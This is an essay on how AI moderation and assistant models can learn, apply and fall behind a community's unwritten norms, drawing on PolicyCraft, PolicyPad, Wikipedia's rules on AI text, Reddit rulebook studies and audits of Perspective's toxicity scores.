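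*Social Contract AI* by Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), an earlier attempt to infer a group's norm from play, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An assistant running on GPT-4 observed simulated players who followed an instruction such as "be selfish" and then wrote a policy for itself. After one revision, its offers closely matched theirs. But an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars became much more generous when dividing grams of medicine, because the researchers had made it altruistic by default. The assistant also learned more slowly when generous players used rude language.

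The researchers also tried a divided group, in which 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic. Of the 20 runs, about 80% produced a selfish assistant and about 20% an altruistic one. The runs as a whole matched the group's split, but each assistant took one side.

### A stable norm and a forming one

The members in *Reading the Room* all know the norm and enforce it every time, and it doesn't change while the newcomer is learning it. The experiment also uses only one newcomer at a time, one set of questions and synthetic norms. Unlike those norms, "low-effort" isn't arbitrary, so a model's general knowledge of what people find lazy could help or mislead it on the forum. Wynn and colleagues leave groups that are still establishing their norms to future work, so their results provide little evidence about how a model would learn a forming norm.

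A model that infers norms from sanctions can mistake disagreement among moderators for a hidden rule. Two of the forum's five moderators delete chatbot captions and the other three keep them, so if each reviews an equal share of posts, about 40% of these captions will be deleted. Suppose a model sees ten of them, four deleted and six kept, and looks for a rule that separates them. A yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the decisions and equally likely to be present or absent has a 2 in 1,024 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the model considers 500 such features, about one will do so on average. The model might then wrongly report, for example, that the forum bans chatbot captions that mention the weather.

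Most of the deleted captions would have stayed up if a different moderator had seen them first, so the X in the counterfactual question is the moderator, not something in the post. A module that has to return a rule will still return one here, when it should report that the moderators disagree.

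## Turning cases into a written rule

If the forum's moderators wrote down what "low-effort" means, newcomers and models would not have to infer it from deletions, and the moderators would find out where they disagree. A written rule helps most when members already agree about a kind of post but newcomers keep getting it wrong, or when moderators who want the same thing disagree about which posts to delete. It helps less with chatbot captions, because members are still arguing about them and would have to agree before anyone could write a rule.

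The easiest starting point is the examples that regulars already give. Somebody proposes a rule, and the others look for posts that it gets wrong. They discuss those posts, amend the rule and put it to a vote.

### One round on the forum

A moderator proposes the rule "No photo without a description". It would remove the box of film and keep the underexposed frame, as nearly everyone wants. Members then look for cases the rule gets wrong. One remembers a superb darkroom print posted without any text. Another invents a dull post that obeys the rule, a photo of a box of film with the text "This is a box of film. I bought it today." Ten members vote on what should happen to each post, regardless of what the rule implies.

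| Post | First rule | Votes to keep, out of 10 | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of film, "look what came today" | Delete | 0 | Delete |
| Underexposed frame with a question about metering | Keep | 9 | Keep |
| Darkroom print with no text | Delete | 9 | Keep |
| Box of film with a dull description | Keep | 1 | Delete |
| Careful scan with a chatbot's caption | Keep | 5 | Keep |

The first rule gives the wrong result for the print and the second box. Members say that the print gives them something to look at and that they learn nothing from the description of the box. They had been using descriptions as a rough sign that a post offered something to other people, so they change the rule to "Every post needs a photograph taken on film, a question, or information that other members can use."

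This rule agrees with the vote on all four posts that have a clear majority. It also allows the chatbot caption, because the post contains a film photograph, although half the voters would delete it. Nobody meant the rule to settle that question, so the moderators add a sentence saying the rule doesn't cover captions written by chatbots. Forty members vote on the revised rule, and 34 support it.

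A week later, somebody notices that the new rule forbids phone pictures of camera shelves. The old rule allowed them with a description, and few members want them deleted. Nobody thought to test the new rule on one, probably because members avoid posting them. An amendment can easily create a new error while fixing an old one, so the group should recheck its earlier cases after every change and look for kinds of post missing from the log.

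### PolicyCraft in two university classes

In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Wikibench, built this procedure into a website and tested it with students who were deciding which uses of generative AI their courses should allow.

The site separates two judgements that people often confuse. When a student attaches a case to a policy, she *labels* it with what the current text implies ("allow", "disallow" or "ambiguous"). She then *votes* on what ought to happen in that case, regardless of the text, and gives a reason. If the label conflicts with the majority vote, the site suggests editing the policy. If the text is ambiguous but most voters have a view, it suggests clarifying the text. If most voters are unsure, it makes no suggestion, because they need to discuss the case before using it to change a rule. Students can therefore see whether they disagree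 about the wording or about the case itself.

Students see other people's votes only after casting their own, and nobody can edit a case that others have voted on. Anyone can edit a policy, but must review the labels on its cases before submitting the change. Since the message follows the majority, a vote of six to four could prompt somebody to rewrite the rule in favour of the six. The forum should probably use the 80% threshold from its survey instead.

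Two of the researchers used the site in their own classes for three days. They randomly split each class into a group with the full site and a group that could write, edit and discuss policies but had no tools for cases. Instructors had set the AI policies in earlier semesters, and this time they gave every group the same three policies to start from.

One resulting policy let students brainstorm project ideas with AI if the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that this wording seemed to forbid, and others voted to allow the case. After the yellow message appeared, someone revised the wording, and the policy won majority support after further changes.

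| | Class 1, no case tools | Class 1, full site | Class 2, no case tools | Class 2, full site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Majority support" was a demanding standard. A policy's upvotes had to exceed its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group, so in a group of 20 who all voted, it needed 16 upvotes. *Entropy* measures how evenly a vote divides. If p is the share of upvotes and q the share of downvotes, then

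entropy = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. A policy with 18 upvotes and 1 downvote has an entropy of 0.30. A policy that would have required students to submit their chat logs received 4 upvotes and 13 downvotes, so its entropy is 0.79. If all 17 voters had opposed it, its entropy would have been 0, so a low average can also reflect agreement that a policy is bad.

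The groups with case tools did better on both measures, but the percentages may overstate the difference. In Class 2, the two groups produced almost the same number of supported policies, but the group without case tools wrote more that failed. The course requirements may have encouraged this, because every student had to complete at least seven actions in each of three periods. Adding a case counted as an action, so students without case tools had to reach seven through policies and discussion alone. The comparison also involves only four groups, whose members influenced one another.

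Students who used the full site said they found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. Specific cases prompted more than half of the policy changes in both conditions, so people evidently think in cases even without the full site. But 32% of changes on the full site addressed a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19% on the other version.

Using cases did not clearly produce better rules. Students from outside the classes rated both sets, and their ratings did not differ significantly. The policies written with cases were more specific. In Class 1, the group without case tools said students could use "specific AI tools" to fix coding errors. The other group allowed AI to write broad pseudocode but not a step-by-step version, and to add comments to finished code if students reviewed the comments. Some of the outside raters liked this detail, but one thought students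 and instructors might struggle to keep track of it. Both instructors condensed the policies themselves before adopting them. The three-day study ended before anyone had to apply the rules, so it can't show whether they made enforcement more consistent.

### Drafting beside a live model

PolicyCraft's users have to predict what a rule will imply. When a rule is for a model, its writers can instead give the model the draft and see what it does. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, began by observing people who couldn't test their drafts this way. In 19 workshops over 15 weeks in 2024, nine mental-health experts helped an American AI company write rules for how its model should respond to questions about mental health.

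Example conversations were the most productive part of the workshops. One expert said that when she kept seeing the same mistake, it needed to become a rule. At other times the group spent a long while on the wording of labels. The experts wrote one rule against playing down a user's feelings because they thought a model, unlike a clinician, would struggle to judge when doing so helps. But they had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't test what else this one might change.

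PolicyPad puts the draft in a shared document and gives each person a private panel with a model that follows the draft. When the group saves a version, the software produces new answers to all the example conversations. The group can also correct an answer together, and another model then suggests a rule that would have led to the corrected answer.

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts in mental health and law, working in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules with it and 25 with a simpler editor. Experts could spot a fault, such as the model deciding whether a risk was worth taking, then write a rule against it and check the model's next answer. At the end, one lawyer said she could see everything the group had discussed in the model's behaviour.

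Experts wrote about 77 statements with PolicyPad, and 40 of them (51.9%) contained something new compared with existing policies such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. With the simpler editor, 10 of about 55 statements (18.2%) did. Several of the new rules required the model to ask for basic facts early on, such as which jurisdiction a legal question concerned.

But the simpler editor also had a live model, so the gap can't show that drafting beside one helps. It must come from PolicyPad's other features, such as the built-in conversations, the shared corrections and the suggested rules. The evidence for the live model comes from what the experts said and did in the sessions. New rules weren't clearly better, either. When experts rated another group's policies, Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in how important the experts considered the contents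 or how much they agreed with them.

The experts also accepted every rule that the software suggested, and one said they liked suggestions that weren't quite right because they gave the group ideas. On the forum, members who have struggled for years to define "low-effort" might accept a fluent definition that doesn't match what they mean by it. The moderators could guard against this by applying the draft rule to last month's posts and asking members to vote on any posts where it changes the decision. They should also check that people understand the rule, since wording that makes one model behave well may be unclear to a newcomer.

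### Where communities get their rules

In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-written wikis on the site Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. Few had a set of rules in mind when they founded their communities, and most adapted rules that others had written. Some Fediverse leaders copied another server's entire list and never changed it.

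The leaders had reasons beyond saving time. The leader of one Fediverse server can block another server, so a respectable list of rules shows other leaders that somebody is moderating it. On Reddit and Fandom, leaders more often used rules to distinguish their community from similar ones. A moderator of two question-and-answer subreddits kept the rules strict in one and loose in the other so each would suit a different kind of discussion.

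A written rule can therefore be weak evidence of what a community enforces. If the photography forum's founder had copied "no low-effort posts" from another site, the phrase would be little guide to what members expect, and a model that relied on it would be following the other site's norm.

Some leaders based their written rules on existing practice. One subreddit's moderators noticed that their rules no longer matched their decisions and rewrote them "just based off of how we actually have been applying them". A wiki's leaders consolidated all their unwritten rules in one overhaul, and another wiki leader tested proposed rules on borderline cases. On one subreddit, the moderators polled members about unpopular rules. When a poll came out about even, as many did, the moderators waited a month and asked again. These are the leaders' own descriptions, and members might describe the events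 differently. Kiene and colleagues could also interview only people whose communities had survived and had rules.

### Literal compliance and forgotten reasons

Even a rule that members write themselves can forbid posts that the norm behind it allows. Suppose someone posts two lines thanking the people who helped her develop her first roll of film. The amended rule forbids the post because it has no photograph, question or useful information. But members might all be glad to see it, and they simply didn't consider thank-you posts when they wrote the rule. A moderator or model that applied the text strictly would then enforce a standard that no member holds.

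Publishing a rule also shows people how to satisfy it without serving its purpose. The forum's moderators usually leave up a post about a new purchase if it asks a question. Once they publish that as a rule, some members will post "new toy, thoughts?" The moderators must then either leave it up, which lets in the posts the rule was meant to exclude, or delete it and rely on the unwritten norm again.

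A group can look for such tricks in advance. PolicyCraft includes an AI assistant that can invent a case in which someone obeys a policy but defeats its purpose, or breaks it while trying to comply. The 32 students interacted with the site's three assistants only 26 times in total, and some preferred real cases. Adding a clause for every trick would also make the rule longer, and the new clauses would themselves need interpreting.

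A rule can also outlast its reason. If the forum limited members to one picture a day when storage was expensive, a later moderator might enforce the limit without knowing why it existed. Leaders can catch this if something prompts them to review the rules, but they have less reason to do so when a forum is doing well. After a television series ended and activity on its subreddit fell, the moderators discussed relaxing their rules to allow fan fiction and memes.

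### Reddit's rulebooks from 2011 to 2023

Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied whether communities remove rules as readily as they add them. They collected archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits and used a language model to sort the rules into 12 categories. They conclude that Reddit's move towards formal rules is irreversible.

Their figures show a weaker trend, in which subreddits tend to accumulate rules but also cut them fairly often. They identified 2,691 rewrites, occasions when a subreddit changed at least half of the mix of categories in its rulebook. The subreddit ended up with more rules in 52% of rewrites and the same number in 7.6%, which leaves about 40% where it had fewer. They also sorted rulebooks into types and found 1,160 moves towards heavier regulation and 796 towards lighter. Rewrites added rules on average in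 every year except 2011, when there were few rewrites, and 2018, when Reddit redesigned the site and the average rewrite removed 1.3 rules.

New communities contribute to the trend. Between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% of each year's new subreddits started with hardly any rules. Later ones increasingly began with a ready-made set of rules, which fits what leaders said about copying. Larger subreddits were also more likely to adopt every kind of rule that Van Koevering and colleagues examined. If the photography forum doubles in size, its moderators should expect pressure to add rules.

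Rules about off-topic and low-effort posts changed least relative to how often they appeared, but there were still about seven changes for every ten monthly observations of such a rule. The measure counts how many rules a subreddit has in each category, so it would miss a reworded rule. It would also miss a change in what moderators delete under the same wording, which matters most for a model that reads only the text. The categories add some uncertainty, because the language model that sorted the rules matched the majority of three human coders on 67% of a test sample, and the coders themselves often disagreed.

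### What newcomers and moderators gain

Despite these costs, a newcomer is usually better off with a rule than without one. She can read it before posting, instead of learning the norm when her post or someone else's is removed. One moderator whom Kiene and colleagues interviewed ran a subreddit for IT professionals, where newcomers kept asking for help with their computers. He added a rule that posts must be relevant to professionals and directed people who wanted help to a separate troubleshooting subreddit. Van Koevering and colleagues cite field experiments by J. Nathan Matias in which simple reminders of norms improved people's conduct, which is some evidence for making norms visible.

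A rule can also make moderators more consistent. The forum's moderators are split three to two over chatbot captions, so six of their ten possible pairs disagree. A member who asked a second moderator to review a decision would get a different answer 60% of the time. A written interim rule would bring that to zero if all five followed it. Communities can adopt such rules while members still disagree, as Wikipedia's editors have done for AI text. Members who still thought the rule was wrong would know what to expect.

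The forum could keep much of this benefit while limiting the harm from literal readings. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing short policies together with the cases that shaped them, much as American courts use both statutes and past decisions. The forum could show the darkroom print and the dull box of film below its amended rule, with a sentence on why members treated them differently. A moderator who saw the thank-you post would then understand that the rule was meant to exclude posts that offer other people nothing. She could leave the post up and add it to the examples.

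## How the model should act while the norm is unsettled

The forum's amended rule doesn't cover chatbot captions, but members keep posting them, and the model has to handle each one. English Wikipedia had the same problem with AI-written text for more than three years. Its editors kept dated records of what they had and hadn't agreed on, so we can work out what a model should have done at different points.

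### How Wikipedia's rule on AI text formed

Wikipedia editors began a major discussion of chatbot text in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. According to Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence, editors overwhelmingly decided in October 2023 not to give official status to a long draft about language models. They reached that decision through a *request for comment*, a formal discussion that usually ends with a written statement of the result. A later, shorter proposal for a large language model policy would have required editors to check a model's output by hand and disclose which model they had used, and it would have let anyone remove text that broke these conditions. The discussion of this proposal ended in January 2024 without consensus for any wording.

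Neither result shows whether editors wanted AI text in articles, because an editor who wanted a total ban and one who wanted no rule could both have opposed a rule that required disclosure. In 2023, some editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove poor AI text. They didn't need a new rule for much of this work, because Wikipedia already required reliable sources.

Editors settled several narrower questions first. After a discussion in December 2024, administrators could discount or hide comments that a chatbot had obviously written. In 2025, editors rejected AI images of living people and then most other AI images. That summer they agreed to delete pages quickly if a model had written them and nobody had reviewed the output. They decided that Markdown, a formatting style common in chatbot answers, wasn't a consistent enough sign of such pages, and they couldn't agree about emojis.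 In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it would show readers machine-written summaries of articles, but it paused the project after editors objected.

Wikipedia's first guideline on writing articles with large language models came from a discussion that opened in October 2025, and Willison (2025) dates its adoption to 24 November. The two-sentence guideline said that the models could be useful but "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. A follow-up proposal to expand it failed, although the result recorded a consensus for better guidelines in the same spirit.

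On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a much broader rule that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces its two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, subject to separate guidance. Futurism and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* both report a 40 to 2 vote, while Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part.

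Such a lopsided vote is good evidence of what the editors who voted wanted, but they were a tiny share of the site's editors. The wider movement was less united. In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the Wikipedian carwilb describes a North American conference where views varied widely and one speaker argued to "release the bots".

### The same request at three dates

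Suppose an editor asks a model to write three paragraphs for an existing article about a lighthouse, using two books she names. A second model scans recent edits and flags some for people to check.

In February 2024, the assistant could have written the paragraphs, because refusing would have enforced a ban that editors had not adopted. It should have told her that editors disagreed about AI text, that she had to check every sentence against the books, and that some of her colleagues would expect her to disclose the assistant's help. The flagging model had no basis for reporting the paragraphs just because a chatbot had written them. But if one of the books didn't exist, it should have reported that at once, because the norm about sources was settled long before ChatGPT.

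By December 2025, the assistant should have refused to write a whole new article, but the guideline still didn't cover her three paragraphs. Long additions can contain the same errors as new articles, but editors had not agreed to extend the ban to them, so the assistant should have mentioned that the rule might soon get stricter and let her decide. The flagging model could now send articles to reviewers on the suspicion that AI wrote them, but it could flag additions to existing articles only if they had some other fault.

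In April 2026, the assistant should have declined to write the paragraphs. It could still have pointed out that the article repeated itself, or corrected the spelling in paragraphs she had written. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, in a copy from June 2026, explains how to apply the exception for copyediting. Fixing punctuation or splitting an overlong sentence is basic copyediting, while rephrasing a passage more thoroughly counts as rewriting. (The page isn't itself a policy or guideline.)

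The flagging model's job changed even more. Under the information page's interpretation, an editor no longer has to find a false statement before acting on AI text, and whoever adds the text has to show that it complies. But this applies only when the text's origin is certain or nearly so, and the page acknowledges that very often it isn't. Quartz also reports that reviewers were warned not to act on writing style alone. So if a paragraph is polished and its citations are accurate, an editor could ask whoever added it about AI use, but shouldn't delete it automatically. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people as they paste text containing a chatbot's metadata.

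The correct responses changed even though the request, and possibly the quality of the paragraphs, stayed the same. Judging the 2024 assistant by the 2026 rule would be unfair, because in 2023 the community had considered a ban too harsh. An assistant that refused every request in 2024 would have matched the later norm more closely, but it would have enforced the wrong norm for two years.

### Five ways to handle an open question

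Of the general policies a model's builder can choose for such cases, the easiest to defend is having the model refer them to people. Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence reports a consensus for preferring human decisions over machine-generated ones until editors understand the implications better. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for turning code into programs, also discussed a draft under which AI would not make the final decision on accepting a contribution (*[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*).

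Referral usually fails because there are too many cases. A chatbot can produce a paragraph in seconds, but a volunteer may have to find two books to check it. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, said that reports about language models were leaving editors "overwhelmed". A model that flagged every paragraph a chatbot might have written would have made this worse. Referral is also little help to an assistant, because the editor with the lighthouse article may have nobody to ask at midnight.

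Following prevailing practice avoids the queue. The model does what members mostly do already, so people can predict its decisions and it introduces no standard of its own. This works well when a community has a practice but hasn't written it down. But on an unsettled question, the answer depends on which members the builder watches. In 2023, AI Cleanup's members were removing chatbot text while some experienced editors found chatbots useful for starting drafts. Whether a model learned to ban or allow chatbot text would have depended on which group it was trained on. Following the majority can also exaggerate how common its choice is. About 60% of the forum's chatbot captions stay up, but a model that followed the majority of moderators would keep all of them.

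The model could instead use its own judgement. The best argument for this is that some harms don't depend on the disputed norm. An invented reference misleads readers whether or not a community permits AI text, so a model that can detect one shouldn't wait for the community to decide. A model may also be able to apply an existing principle to a new case. For example, Wikipedia's policy on sources already gave editors a good reason to distrust text that nobody had checked.

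But the model may misunderstand the principles it is applying. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) reports that in August 2025, editors rejected a proposal by Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, to give authors AI feedback on their drafts, after ChatGPT had misstated the site's policies. A newer model might well state the policies correctly, but it would still have no authority to decide what Wikipedia's editors should accept. And if thousands of communities relied on the same model, it could settle all their disputes in the same way.

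An assistant can describe the disagreement and leave the decision to the user. In February 2024, this would have been honest and practical. The editor was a member of the community, she could read the earlier discussions, and other editors could hold her responsible for what she published. It works less well when the user benefits and the burden falls on other people. An editor who wants a long article quickly will probably decide that the permissive side has the better arguments, and volunteers will have to check the result. Describing a disagreement also becomes misleading once the community has resolved it. An assistant that called AI text "controversial" in April 2026 would have left out the most important fact, that the rule prohibited it. A moderating model may have no suitable user to ask, since whoever wrote a disputed post will nearly always choose to keep it.

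A model that helps the community deliberate might end the dispute, which none of these policies does. It could collect comparable cases, find earlier discussions, or show where two members disagree about a fact rather than a principle. Wikibench, which lets Wikipedia's editors label edits and discuss their disagreements, shows that software can support such work without choosing the answer. Jimmy Wales has suggested that AI could summarise long discussions for editors who arrive late.

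Deliberation is slow, and the model has to handle each post in the meantime. Wikipedia took 39 months to get from its first major discussion to the March rule. A model can also influence the result by choosing which cases and arguments to show people. This is especially awkward when people are debating AI text, because a chatbot's summary is an example of what they are debating. Wikipedia's editors may also hide comments that a chatbot obviously wrote, since they want to discuss what actual people think. A model that contributed its own arguments would therefore break a norm they have already settled.

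The best policy depends partly on the model's job. An assistant should usually describe the disagreement, as long as it also warns the user what other members will expect of her. A moderating model should follow practice where members agree, and refer a post to a person when that person could find out something the model can't. It does best to use its own judgement only for harms such as invented references. Disputes over the norm itself need deliberation, but a moderating model that only outputs a score can't distinguish these disputes from difficult posts.

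### A referral rule for the forum

When the forum does have a norm, the moderators can calculate which posts the model should refer to them. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs 10 points, because a newcomer may leave for good. Wrongly keeping a low-effort post costs 2, and asking a moderator costs 1. If *p* is the probability that a post breaches the norm, the expected costs are:

keep = 2p

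remove = 10(1 − p)

refer = 1

The model should keep a post if p is below 0.5, because the expected loss from keeping it, 2p, is then less than the loss of 1 from referring it. It should remove a post if p is above 0.9, because the expected loss from removing it, 10(1 − p), is then less than 1. It should refer everything in between.

| Post | p | Cost of keeping | Cost of referring | Cost of removing | Decision |
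|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposed frame with a question | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5 | Keep |
| Screenshot of film prices, titled "ouch" | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.0 | Refer |
| Box of film, "look what came today" | 0.97 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.3 | Remove |

The moderators would have to read few posts. Suppose that in a month of 1,000 posts the model removes 20, of which 19 are low-effort, and refers 30 to the moderators, of which 21 are low-effort. It keeps the other 950, including 10 low-effort posts that it misses. The penalty is 10 points for the wrongful removal, 30 for the referrals and 20 for the missed posts, or 60 in total. If the model kept the 30 doubtful posts instead, it would avoid the 30 points for referrals but incur 42 for the low-effort posts among them. Referral is therefore better here, but by only 12 points.

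The calculation assumes that moderators are always right. If they are wrong one time in ten, the expected loss from referring a post is 1 + 0.1 × (2p + 10(1 − p)), or 2 − 0.8p. The model should then refer only posts with p between about 0.71 and 0.87. It makes sense to refer fewer posts when moderators are less reliable.

The model's score may also differ from p, for example if half of its training data were removed posts. A score of 0.9 then means that a post like this is nine times as likely to appear among the removed posts as among the others. On the forum, the odds that a post is low-effort are 1 to 19 before the score is considered. The score raises them to 9 to 19, so p is only 0.32 and the model should keep the post. It should refer a post only if the score is at least 0.95, and remove one only if the score is at least about 0.994. The builder can test the conversion by collecting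 many posts with a p of about 0.8 and checking whether moderators judge about 80% of them low-effort.

Other communities would need different penalties. A wrongful deletion on Wikipedia is easy to undo, while an invented source may mislead readers for years. If the penalty were 4 points for wrongly removing a paragraph and 8 for wrongly keeping one, the model would refer the paragraph from a probability of 0.125 and remove it above 0.75. The community should set these penalties itself, because they depend on how it weighs disappointing a newcomer against misleading a reader.

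### Why p has no clear meaning for a contested post

A builder could apply the same formula to the chatbot caption. She would first need to decide what p measures, and several plausible choices lead to different decisions. The first two values here are invented, and the other two come from the forum's survey and its moderators.

| What p might measure | Value | What the rule would do |
|---|---|---|
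| The chance that a chatbot wrote the caption | 0.95 | Remove |
| The chance that the forum will eventually ban such captions | 0.70 | Refer |
| The share of members who would delete it | 0.50 | Refer |
| The chance that a randomly chosen moderator would delete it | 0.40 | Keep |

The forum has no norm on captions yet, so none of these is the probability that the caption breaches one. Moderators could resolve the model's uncertainty about the "ouch" screenshot, but the question about the caption has no answer, even if everyone knows exactly what the post contains and who wrote it. The builder also can't check the model's probabilities, because nobody can say how many of the captions with a p of 0.7 were breaches.

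The penalties have the same problem. A *wrongful* removal carries a ten-point penalty, but members who dislike chatbot captions don't think that removing one is wrong.

The forecast is probably the best candidate, since the forum could eventually check it. But acting on a forecast means enforcing a rule before anyone has adopted it. Even a correct prediction in January 2024 of Wikipedia's 2026 ban would not have justified removing other editors' work for the next two years. The model's removals can also influence which rule the members choose.

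Sending each caption to one moderator doesn't help either. Referral is worth a point on the screenshot because the moderator knows something that the model doesn't, but on the caption she can only add her own vote. If 20 captions arrive in a month and the model sends each to a random moderator, the outcomes will depend on who happens to see them. Someone may later mistake these private decisions for the forum's established practice, although the members never discussed it.

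An open discussion includes members who aren't moderators, and it can deal with all 20 captions at once. The moderators could start a thread with four or five real examples, such as a chatbot caption on a careful scan, one that gets the camera wrong, and one the photographer has labelled as AI-written. The model should leave captions up during the discussion and add each new one to a list members can see. Leaving them up favours one side for now, but it is easier to delete a post later than to bring back a member who left because of a deletion.

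This works only if the model can recognise contested posts. Before it calculates p, it can check whether a post is of a kind on which the survey found a lasting split. For unfamiliar kinds, it could occasionally ask two moderators separately. Random pairs disagree on 60% of chatbot captions, so sending three captions, each to a new pair, gives a 94% chance of at least one disagreement. Once a pair disagrees, the model should stop referring captions and ask for a discussion.

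The moderators can give the model an interim rule before the discussion finishes. On the forum for NixOS, an open-source operating system, moderators published interim rules on AI text while the project's leadership was still preparing rules for the whole organisation (NixOS's *Discourse LLM Policy*). The photography forum could let chatbot captions stay for two months if the poster discloses them. Then p would again clearly mean the probability that a chatbot wrote the caption and the poster didn't disclose it. That is a question of fact, which a moderator can help answer by asking the poster.

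Asking is better than trusting a detector, even a fairly good one. Wiki Education, a charity that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, ran a detector on years of student work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch. Its instructors still treat a flag as the start of a conversation, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Some flags correctly identified AI text that was already in the articles before the students edited them.

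### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The forum's model will probably come from a company that has already trained it how to act when people disagree. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral language and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly. On Wikipedia in February 2024, a model following this guidance would have described the disagreement over AI text without taking a side, but told the editor directly if one of her references didn't exist.

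Anthropic also discusses new norms, though mostly those of Claude's own work. It describes the AI collaborator as a new role without a tested tradition of professional norms, and hopes Claude will perform it well even without clear guidance. It also wants Claude to have a strong default towards conventional behaviour and be wary of making different ways of life more alike. During long tasks, when waiting for a person would slow the work, Claude should look for a way to ask a question or make its choices clear and reversible. Leaving a caption up and listing it for discussion fits that advice.

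The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is broadly similar. By default, OpenAI asks its models to be objective, to present significant viewpoints fairly when people disagree, and to avoid steering users towards an agenda. When instructions are unclear, a model should try to work out what the people who gave them would want. It may need to ask a question if a wrong guess would cause significant problems.

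Both companies therefore prefer that a model describe a disagreement rather than resolve it. This suits an assistant better than a moderator, because a balanced account of both sides doesn't tell the forum's software whether to delete a caption. The documents also don't explain how to decide whether a small community's norm has formed. But both companies let a business or community give the models instructions for its own setting, so the forum can fill these gaps with a *policy prompt*, a written standard that the model applies to each post. The prompt should list the contested kinds of post, state any interim rule and the date it expires, and tell the model to leave other contested posts up until members have discussed them.

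## What happens when the norm changes and the model does not

The forum's interim rule on chatbot captions expires after two months, but the rest of the model's standard has no expiry date. Suppose film becomes scarce the following year. A phone picture of an unopened box of film, titled "look what came today", used to be the clearest case of a low-effort post. Now it shows other members that some shop still has stock, and when the builder repeats her survey, seven in ten voters choose to keep it. The model still deletes such posts because last year's moderators did.

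A model is *frozen* if it stays at the standard of one date while the community's standard moves. This harms the people whose posts disappear, but members' views can keep developing. *Lock-in* occurs when a frozen model also slows or stops the community's own change. Members who see boxes disappear may conclude that everyone else still dislikes boxes. They stop posting them and perhaps start reporting them, so the new norm never takes hold, even though most members privately favour it.

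In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of a similar problem, which they called "value lock". They worried that models trained on older text would entrench older, less inclusive language just when social movements were trying to change it.

Regular retraining doesn't always help. Suppose the model deletes 80% of the box posts by itself, and the moderators review the other 20% and keep them all. In the new log, 80% of box posts will be marked low-effort. A classifier trained on it will probably learn the old rule again, and next year's log will look the same. Density scores can preserve an old standard in a similar way, since they penalise whatever the archive lacks.

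### Perspective's errors with dialect and slurs

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day. It is a good case for studying whether a model keeps applying an old norm after the norm has changed, because offensive words change their meaning and groups sometimes reclaim slurs used against them.

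*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and reports that the tool disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Perspective receives only the text, with no information about the speaker or the listener, so a word gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or an attacker. Newer training data can't fully solve that problem, because reclaiming a slur changes who may say it to whom.

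An earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), gives a more mixed picture. The researchers sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the acceptable texts in Civil Comments, a dataset published by Jigsaw itself, and 42.3% of those in HateXplain. It also missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hatred is mostly implicit. Two of the researchers read a sample of the false alarms. They attributed 23% of Perspective's to slurs, 5% to dialect and none to reclaimed words, although they found problems with reclaimed words at other services. They also judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were in fact hateful.

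None of this proves that Perspective became outdated. To show that, researchers would need a community's judgements from two dates. Suppose the forum's model agrees with the majority on 90 of the 100 posts in January's survey. In July it makes the same decisions, but members vote again and it agrees with them on only 78. The 12 new disagreements come from members changing their minds, while the original ten were errors from the start. Perspective's trouble with dialect is probably an error from the start, since people already spoke African-American English before 2017.

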